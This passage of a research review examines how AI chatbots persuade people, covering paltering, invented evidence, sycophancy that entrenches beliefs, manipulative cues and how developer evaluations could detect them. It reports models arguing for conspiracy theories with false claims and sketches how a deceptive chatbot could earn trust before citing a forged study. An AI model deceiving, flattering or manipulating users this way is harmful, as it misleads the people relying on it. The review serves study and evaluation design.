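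Costello and colleagues attribute much of what remained to paltering. The model picked out suggestive facts, left out context, and combined true statements to imply something false. An AI could do the same to a resident of the smelter town. It might say that the dust contains nickel, that inhaled nickel can damage the lungs, and that visits to the local clinic rose last winter, without mentioning that visits rose just as much in towns with no smelter.

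The AI also paltered without the instruction. In the first two experiments, it was free to invent evidence, but most of its claims were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. However, accuracy was not randomly assigned, and a theory with more facts behind it may be easier to defend both accurately and persuasively.

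This method goes a step further than Ladislav Bittman's advice to make a message mostly true. To catch the deception, a checker has to know what the AI left out. That is harder for a reader who already believes the dust causes asthma, because the conclusion won't seem to need more evidence.

### Four models, two kinds of behaviour

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with one of four leading models of early 2026. The researchers kept each developer's normal safeguards in place but gave the models permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

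| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and it refused in 15.6% of cases. A very capable model can therefore resist promoting conspiracy theories, but the results for the other three show that a developer's normal safeguards don't guarantee this.

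Among the three models that cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the evidence that false claims add little persuasive power of their own.

Researchers have tested later models in persuasion experiments, but on different subjects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, GPT-5.4 argued for assigned positions on British policy. These were ordinary political opinions, so the experiments didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would promote a conspiracy theory or resist as GPT-5.2 did.

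Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people likely to post in its favour fell by 24 points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share likely to post in its favour rose by only about 9 points with each model, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

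People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. This should slow the spread of a falsehood that an AI has taught them. But it also means friends and critics may never hear the belief and object to it, so the person could go on holding it.

### Warning people beforehand

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked with GPT-4.1 about housing, or with Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political topics.

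The warning reduced the AI's influence by 48% (95% interval 37 to 59%), a modest drop of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no reliable difference beyond the general warning. Participants' overall trust in AI did not fall significantly.

Knowing that a chatbot will try to persuade them doesn't make people immune. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew this, according to Nature Asia, and their views still shifted.

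The main limitation for falsehoods that fit people's existing beliefs is that the AI nearly always argued against the participant's position. Only people who started near the middle could get an AI that argued for the side they leaned towards. The warning therefore mostly gave people another reason to resist arguments they already disliked. Motivated reasoning would predict that the warning has less effect when the AI agrees with them.

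The warning may also have made people discount everything the AI said, including accurate information. Orchinik and Rand did not test factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and they add that warnings may work differently on them.

### Correcting people afterwards

Costello and colleagues did not let participants leave with a belief that the AI had given them. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the earlier transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 17.7 points and left it 5.8 points below its starting level. (These are separate estimates, so they don't add up exactly with the earlier rise of 13.7 points.)

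People who heard only an argument against their theory are a better comparison than the starting level, because the corrective conversation was also an argument against the theory. Their belief ended 12.1 points below where it began. By that standard, the correction was incomplete, because people who had first heard the case for the theory still believed it about 6.3 points more than they otherwise would have.

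This remainder could be a continued influence effect, but the two conversations also differed. The correction focused on the earlier false claims, while the AI that argued only against the theory could use any argument. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same corrective conversation to people who had never heard the AI promote the theory.

The conditions also favoured the correction. It came within minutes and addressed the false claims one by one, and participants were then asked directly about a theory they had just heard rebutted. Outside an experiment, a correction often comes much later, if at all, and rarely addresses everything the person heard.

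Delaying a correction could help or hurt. In the 2025 experiments on political opinions, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The belief may therefore be weaker by the time a correction arrives, but the person may already have repeated the claim to friends or used it to interpret other news.

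Even when AI corrects people successfully, they don't seem to learn to spot misinformation themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that steered them towards the right answer, and then judged new pairs alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it, but their accuracy on the new pairs they judged alone was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

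Rani and colleagues conclude that relying on AI may erode people's own ability to spot misinformation, but the evidence that people gained no lasting skill is stronger than the evidence that they lost any. Participants' accuracy on pairs they judged before talking to the chatbot did not change significantly over the month. The sample was small, each session included only a few items, and boredom could have lowered the later scores. Still, someone who depends on a chatbot for corrections has to suspect a claim before asking about it, and people seldom suspect claims they agree with.

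The conspiracy experiments excluded the people who might be hardest to correct. Costello and colleagues chose undecided participants because committed believers and sceptics might differ in other ways that would confuse the results. A resident who is already 85% sure that the smelter's dust causes asthma would have been too certain to take part. Such a person has more reason to accept an AI's false evidence without checking it, and may be less willing to give it up. Costello and colleagues leave it to future research whether AI can entrench people who already believe.

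## What happens when AI argues in the direction a user already leans?

The closest evidence on whether AI can entrench people's existing views comes from research on sycophancy. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 language models and all of them shifted their answers towards the user's political bias.

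### Agreeing with people about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question their views, and a third with the ordinary GPT-4o. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

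Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small compared with the nine or ten points by which chatbots moved people in the persuasion experiments, though people who already lean one way have less room to move.

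Ordinary GPT-4o did not make users' views significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The experiments therefore show that an AI can entrench political views when someone instructs it to agree, but not that chatbots do this by default.

People also saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although both were following one-sided instructions. A supporter of regulation who discussed the smelter with an agreeable chatbot would probably think they had consulted a neutral source.

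The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tried to separate the effect of facts from that of validation. Some chatbots gave facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, the agreeable one left people more extreme than the challenging one did, but without facts the two had similar effects. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on attitudes, while validation explains why people enjoy the conversation. This fits the finding that AI persuades mostly through facts. But Iyer compares two chatbots that push people in opposite directions, so some of the gap could come from the challenging facts making people more moderate.

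### Why agreeable examples mislead a careful reasoner

A chatbot that supplies only facts supporting a user's belief can mislead even someone who reasons without error and doesn't care whether that belief turns out to be right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves this.

A person has some initial evidence, *d₀*, and considers several explanations for it. Their belief in each explanation *h* is p(h | d₀). They pick one explanation, *h\**, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tell the AI. An honest AI would ignore *h\** and reply with an example, *d₁*, drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic AI draws an example from the world as it would be if *h\** were true. The person doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' theorem as if the example were ordinary evidence:

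p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁ | d₀).

The term on the right of the division sign is how likely the person thought the example was, averaged over all the explanations they considered. But the AI chose its example by using one of those same explanations, picked in proportion to the person's belief. The AI therefore produces each example exactly as often as the person expected to see it. In an average over many such people, the two quantities cancel and leave

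average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

The group's average belief in each explanation stays the same. The calculation doesn't depend on which explanation is true, so the conversations can't bring the group closer to the truth. But an individual who keeps naming the same explanation keeps getting examples that fit it, and becomes more and more certain of it.

An invented example shows both results. Suppose a hundred residents each think there is a 60% chance that the smelter's dust is harmful, so sixty tell a chatbot that the dust is harmful and forty say it is harmless. The chatbot tells each resident about eight children who moved to the neighbourhood. If the dust is harmful, three in four such children start to wheeze, and if it is harmless, one in four do.

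| What the resident told the chatbot | Typical cases shown | Belief that the dust is harmful, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" (60 residents) | 6 wheezing, 2 healthy | 60% | 99% |
| "Harmless" (40 residents) | 2 wheezing, 6 healthy | 60% | 2% |

The average is still about 60%, but everyone is now almost certain, and they disagree. With an honest chatbot, all hundred would have seen similar cases and moved towards the same answer.

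If the chatbot has many real cases to choose from, it can mislead users without inventing anything, by picking six children who wheeze and two who don't.

The proof assumes that people name an explanation with a probability equal to their confidence in it. In practice, someone who is 60% sure the dust is harmful will probably say that it is. If all hundred residents did so, they would all end up 99% sure of harm, and their average confidence would move a long way in the direction they already leaned. That would make them more accurate if the dust is harmful and less accurate if it isn't.

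The argument also assumes that users mistake the examples for a fair sample, which is the same error as trusting a flattering source because it agrees with them. Someone who knew that the chatbot was choosing cases to match what they had said would learn nothing from them and should stay at 60%. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a second model in which even an ideal reasoner spirals into false confidence, because each validation leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea.

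### A game with even numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They recruited 557 people online and asked them to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but the example leads people to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right and then received a new sequence from GPT-5.1.

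One group of participants used an AI instructed to choose sequences that fitted their guess, and a second used one instructed to choose sequences that violated it. A third group received random even numbers from a list prepared in advance. A fourth used the default GPT-5.1, with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Sequences from the AI | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
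|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot's users did about as badly as people in the confirming condition, who saw only sequences that fitted their guess, and both groups became more confident. Every sequence in the confirming condition also obeyed the true rule, so people could keep a guess like "increases by two" even though all the evidence they saw was accurate. In a fifth group, where the AI was told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. Flattery seems to have mattered less than which examples people saw.

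More people dropped out of the random condition than the others, perhaps because it was frustrating. The dropouts don't explain the gap, because even if all of them had failed, about a quarter of people in the random condition would have found the rule.

It is less clear that the default chatbot was being sycophantic, because 8-10-12 is an obvious example to give after 2-4-6, whatever the user has guessed. Batista and Griffiths leave the cause to future research, but one possibility they suggest is that models treat a request for help as a request to verify the guess. The game also has no stakes, and players have no prior attachment to their guesses. Unlike the players, a supporter of regulation has heard opposing arguments before and could recall some that the chatbot leaves out.

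### Sycophantic advice that brought people together

The strongest evidence against the fear of entrenchment comes from a much broader experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to invest in shares and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they leaned, then either decided alone, talked with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

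The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

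The favoured explanation is that people learn from the chatbot's answers and allow for its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. Users who expect some flattery can discount it, but more flattery than they are used to may still mislead them.

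This result is compatible with the number game. The chatbot in the decision tasks still devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side, which gave people a reason to reconsider. Participants in the number game who saw only fitting sequences had no such reason. Whether the opposing evidence appears at all may matter more than how agreeable a chatbot sounds.

The decisions also differed from beliefs about a smelter because most participants had just encountered the problem and had no group ties or reputation at stake in their answer. The political experiments tested firmer views, and the ordinary chatbot did not entrench those views or clearly moderate them.

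### Growing surer without changing sides

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 Americans 24 statements each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated each statement on a slider that they could not leave at the midpoint, read an AI's response and rated it again. The study recorded belief switches, where someone changed sides, and belief shifts, which measured how far someone moved towards or away from the AI's position, whether or not they changed sides. Counting only switches would miss most of what an agreeable AI could do.

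In 28.7% of all trials, the AI agreed with the participant and the participant became more confident. This happened in about half of the trials in which the AI agreed, and it was more common than the AI persuading someone to change sides, which happened in 21.0% of all trials. The AI was always right about the factual statements, so much of this added confidence was an improvement. If the AI had made participants more confident in false answers, counting only how many changed sides would have missed the harm.

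Wu and colleagues also varied the style of the responses. Those with more facts, statistics and citations moved people further. Responses in a neutral tone moved beliefs by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for very confident ones and 10.6 for hesitant ones. The neutral tone also made people more likely to change sides than the hesitant one did. The very confident tone did not, though it did shift how strongly people believed something. If that holds for falsehoods, a very confident tone might be enough to strengthen the beliefs of an audience that already agrees, while converting opponents would take a more neutral one.

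### Do people notice, and do they mind?

Users who recognised and disliked sycophancy could protect themselves by choosing a more independent chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the chatbot to accept wrong answers, the objective version still answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

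Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four chatbots. They rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than all the others. Its average score for trust was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. People did not rate the ordinary version differently from the sycophantic ones, so they gave no sign of noticing, or minding, a large difference in reliability. But the participants did not test the chatbots' accuracy, and the objective version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing.

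The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in roughly 37% of discussions. But people moved further from the neutral point in 19% of discussions with the objective version and 26 to 28% with the others. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Both differences are in the direction the thesis predicts, but Naveed and Fain present the first only as a description, and the second is uncertain once they allow for the number of tests they ran.

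People seem to want some agreement from a chatbot, but not an unlimited amount. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for personal advice. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective. So some users notice the difference and choose agreement for other reasons. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

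Ibrahim and colleagues studied longer use by following 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than those with a neutral one. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, unlike participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, who did so after one conversation. The topics in the three-week study were personal dilemmas, where sycophancy may do a different kind of damage. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship.

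### When people think the AI is on the other side

People are easier to persuade when they see a chatbot as neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person then discussed a claim they believed with GPT-4.1, which tried to change their mind with truthful arguments. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

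Without any message, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, so the message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16 to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more with the chatbot.

The message worked whether or not the misconception suited the person's own party, which suggests that trust in the source mattered separately from agreement with the claim. Scrutiny can also help people stay wrong, as it did here, when they argued more against an AI that was right.

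DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell anyone that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment can't show whether that message would make people argue less. A chatbot that agrees with people may make them argue less even without the message, since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased.

### Accidental agreement and deliberate exploitation

Ordinary sycophancy is accidental in the sense that nobody has chosen what the user should believe. The chatbot affirms the user's existing belief because training has made it agreeable. Someone trying to deceive the user would start with a particular falsehood and have the chatbot agree with the user to get it accepted.

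Most of these experiments did not plant a specific falsehood. Opinions about gun control are neither true nor false, and the sequences in the number game were accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports a closer test, in which researchers added wrong beliefs to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Models trained to be warm made 11 percentage points more errors than the original models on these questions, compared with 6.8 points more on questions without an added belief. The test did not measure whether anyone believed the models' answers.

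The reassuring result from the decision tasks may not carry over to a deliberate campaign. An ordinary chatbot that agrees with a resident about the dust may still mention pollen or a bad winter. A forger's chatbot can leave these out and cite the invented nickel study. A user who expects flattery can discount the chatbot's praise, but doing so won't show them that the study doesn't exist.

The forger could also build up trust first. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is reliable, and that an unreliable one would answer at random. If the chatbot makes three separate claims that the resident already considered 80% likely, the resident's trust in it should rise from 0.5 to 0.80. The chatbot could make three true claims and then present the fabricated study.

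*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares pushing an existing belief with pushing a new one, but only in a simulation between AI agents. One model tried to make another, which was playing a survey respondent, more extreme. It was more successful when it amplified a belief the character considered important than when it promoted a trivial one, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Seckin and colleagues state that the study is not meant to show how vulnerable people are to AI.

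## How should evaluations of AI persuasion test for this?

Some AI developers now test new models for persuasion or manipulation. These tests mostly measure whether people change their minds. A model that made people surer of falsehoods that fit their existing beliefs could pass, because nobody would change sides.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a measure such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance and health studies, they rated their preference between two invented investment funds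 or two invented food supplements.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups talked with an AI that had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one of these groups, the AI also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other, not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group turned over flip cards with written arguments for one side. Everyone then gave their position again.

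If the AI or the cards argued for the side a person already leaned towards, or the person had started at exactly 50, the researchers counted whether the belief grew stronger. If the argument went against the person's leaning, they counted whether the person changed sides. The odds ratios below divide the odds of each outcome after talking with the AI by the odds after reading the cards, so a ratio of 1 means the AI and the cards were equally persuasive.

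| Domain | AI's instructions | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Use manipulative tactics | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Public policy | Hidden goal only | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Finance | Use manipulative tactics | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Finance | Hidden goal only | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
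| Health | Use manipulative tactics | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Health | Hidden goal only | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |

The two columns can't be compared directly because they have different thresholds, so we can't conclude from them that AI is better at converting opponents on policy and better at encouraging supporters in finance. A belief counted as stronger only if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to their end of the scale, so someone at 60 had to reach 80 and someone at 90 had to reach 95. A person counted as flipped just by crossing 50, which took a couple of points for someone at 49 and more than forty for someone at 10.

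If the scores were probabilities, the threshold for a stronger belief would require the odds to increase by a factor of between two and three, wherever the person started. That sensibly allows for people near the end of the scale having less room to move, although it treats a move from 60 to 79 as no change. The increase in the odds needed for a flip would vary much more with the starting score, from slight for the person at 49 to about ninefold for the person at 10.

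The odds ratios also exaggerate some differences. In finance, 17% of people who read agreeable cards grew surer, compared with 49% of those who talked with the manipulative AI. For flips, the figures were 35% and 65%. The AI therefore raised the two outcomes by similar amounts, about 32 and 30 percentage points, even though the odds ratios were 4.76 and 3.44.

Another limitation is that the comparison group's cards also argued for one side, so the studies measure how much more persuasive the AI was than static text, not how much it changed beliefs overall. In the health studies, the cards imitated reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the AI looks weak there.

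Akbulut and colleagues also measured what people did afterwards. In the policy studies, 34% of people who read cards were willing to sign a petition, compared with 40% of those who talked with the manipulative AI. Donations also rose, but not reliably. In finance, people who had talked with either AI were more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. Such actions could reveal strengthened beliefs that a rating scale misses, since someone who already agreed might become willing to sign only after the conversation. We can't check this from the published counts, because they combine people who agreed with the AI from the start and people who did not.

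This evaluation comes closer than most to testing congruent persuasion, because it separately counts people whom the AI pushed further in the direction they already leaned. But it did not plant a specific falsehood, and participants had no long-held beliefs about the funds and supplements because these were invented. The researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the organisations asking for donations did not exist. Since participants couldn't check claims, the studies can't show who would have tried to.

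### Cues that look like friendliness

Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, doubt about the user's surroundings, doubt about the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

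None of the eight cues covers an appeal to beliefs the user already holds, or a false claim to speak for a source the user trusts. Suppose a chatbot tells a supporter of regulation that they were right to worry about the dust, and cites a forged university study as confirmation. The judge would probably find no cue in that message.

Two cues on the list, attacks on an out-group and doubt about the user's surroundings, may still help detect part of the problem. Both were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. An attack on people the audience already dislikes often fits what the audience believes, and doubt about the news or other institutions could make a later correction less credible. But these are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

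Adding a cue for shared beliefs is feasible. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used a list of 40 techniques that includes affirmation, shared values and alliance building. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models about everyday questions. Of the 7,657 responses they analysed, all but three contained at least one technique, most often an appeal to logic. Finding a single technique therefore can't separate manipulation from ordinary help, so a judge would have to look for a combination, such as an appeal to the user's beliefs in support of a false claim.

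*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) offers a starting point for testing the source route. In one condition of its 120-person experiment, the AI presents its responses as guidance from experts or officials.

Any new cue will be hard to judge consistently. DeepMind's judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a difficult set. Experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed with ordinary raters even less. An appeal to shared beliefs would probably be harder to identify than a threat or a false deadline because it resembles politeness.

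### Counting attempts

Experiments on people are slow, and on the most dangerous topics they would be unethical. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by measuring how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not it would succeed.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) has 600 topics in six equal groups, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and violent crime. One language model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model judges whether the reply was an attempt to persuade. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk the simulated user into joining ISIS. Many of the models tested argued for harmful ideas, and removing their safeguards made some of them do so more often. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the same judge in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*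 to count how often models actually argued for a conspiracy theory.

Kowal and colleagues define a persuasion attempt broadly enough to include reinforcing a belief. But in the experiments they report, the model always has to argue for a claim that the simulated user initially disbelieves, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100.

This would be easy to change, since the software already allows any starting belief. Researchers could run the same topics with users whose belief starts between 80 and 100 and see whether the models refuse less often. A model that won't argue a sceptic into a conspiracy theory might still encourage a believer, especially if it is sycophantic. Researchers would also need to test the judge on these conversations, because it might mistake encouragement for simple agreement.

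Simulated users are cheap enough to use in testing every new model, but they don't behave like real people. When DeepMind's researchers told the AI to manipulate, its responses contained manipulative cues 64.5% of the time with simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones. They think the difference probably arose because the two kinds of participant behaved differently in conversation. A simulated supporter of regulation could also make results misleading by accepting a false study more readily than a real supporter would.

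### What developers and regulators require

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy for severe risks, sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to severe, large-scale harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches it. The definition of harmful manipulation leaves open whether making people more certain of what they already believe counts as substantially changing their beliefs.

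Anthropic has two tiers for a model's ability to run influence campaigns. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

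Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports tests of the underlying model in a simulated social media environment. The researchers used a version with reduced safety training to measure what it could do if it didn't refuse. It scored 29.5 out of 32 when told to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and 28.5 when told to inflame divisions in a population with emotionally charged messages suited to each group's culture. The ordinary versions refused both tasks.

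The second task is closer to congruent persuasion than a test that begins with sceptics, because a message that inflames a group usually builds on a grievance the group already has. But other copies of Claude played the audience. Anthropic calls the second-tier result inconclusive because the model scored near the top of what the test can measure, and because simulated users can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief. The company says it is developing a more realistic test.

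OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which risks the company tests for most closely, and some critics objected, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra puts the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks first.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who sign the safety chapter of Europe's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer could write a scenario in which a chatbot gives false evidence to people who already agree with its conclusion, and then test for this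 behaviour.

### What an average can hide

Even a test with real people can miss the problem if it reports only how far opinions moved. Suppose an evaluator shows the harm version of the nickel study to two groups, asks how likely it is that the dust causes asthma, and later corrects the falsehood. The average answers in this invented example are as follows.

| Audience | Before | After the false claim | After the correction | Share of the shift that survived |
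|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the claim | 55 | 70 | 62 | 47% |
| Leaning against the claim | 25 | 40 | 28 | 20% |

Both groups moved 15 points at first, so an evaluator who stopped there would conclude that existing beliefs made no difference. An evaluator who included a correction but combined the groups would find that a third of the shift survived, although that fraction would be wrong for each group separately.

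Persuasion of firm believers is even easier to overlook. Suppose a third group goes from 85 to 95. It seems the least affected because it moved the fewest points, but it reacted as if it had received the strongest evidence. The change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, measures how much evidence it would take to justify a shift. That change is 1.21 from 85 to 95, compared with 0.65 from 55 to 70 and 0.69 from 25 to 40.

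But log-odds magnify small movements near the ends of the scale. Someone who slides a marker to 99 instead of 97, perhaps by accident, appears to have moved by 1.12. Evaluators should report both measures and let people near the ends give finer answers, such as "1 chance in 200". In the example, the first two groups differ on either measure, and in log-odds they keep 45% and 22% of the shift.

Recruiting only undecided people, as Costello and colleagues did, avoids the problem of the scale but reveals nothing about firm believers.

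An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. If a sycophantic chatbot makes supporters of regulation eight points more favourable and an equal number of opponents eight points less favourable, the average change is zero, even though both groups have become more extreme.

### An experiment that could detect the problem

A better experiment would vary whether a claim is true, whether it fits its audience's beliefs, and whether an AI or a static text presents it. This gives eight combinations. A ninth group would answer the same questions without receiving a message.

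Evaluators could base the test material on the smelter story. They would recruit supporters and opponents of tighter pollution limits and ask for their views some weeks beforehand, so that the questions didn't reveal the test's purpose. They would then prepare four short reports about nickel dust, two describing real studies and two describing invented ones. In each pair, one study would find harm and the other would find none. Each participant would see one report. Including real studies would let evaluators measure how well participants tell real studies from invented ones, separately from how readily they answer "true" in general.

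Each report should go to both audiences, since some reports will be more convincing than others whatever the audience believes. Suppose the two invented studies get these results:

| Invented study | Supporters who believe it | Opponents who believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds harm | 60% | 40% |
| Finds no harm | 30% | 50% |

An evaluator who tested only supporters would attribute a 30-point difference to congruence. Across both audiences, 55% believe the study that fits their view and 35% believe the one that doesn't, a difference of 20 points. The other 10 points arise because the harm study is more believable overall. Swapping the reports also cancels out any difference in how readily each side believes studies in general.

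The AI and the static text should use the same fixed set of claims. Otherwise the AI might give supporters and opponents different evidence, and nobody could tell whether the evidence or its fit with their trusted beliefs caused any difference in the results. Some variation is unavoidable because people raise different objections, so fact-checkers would need to read the transcripts.

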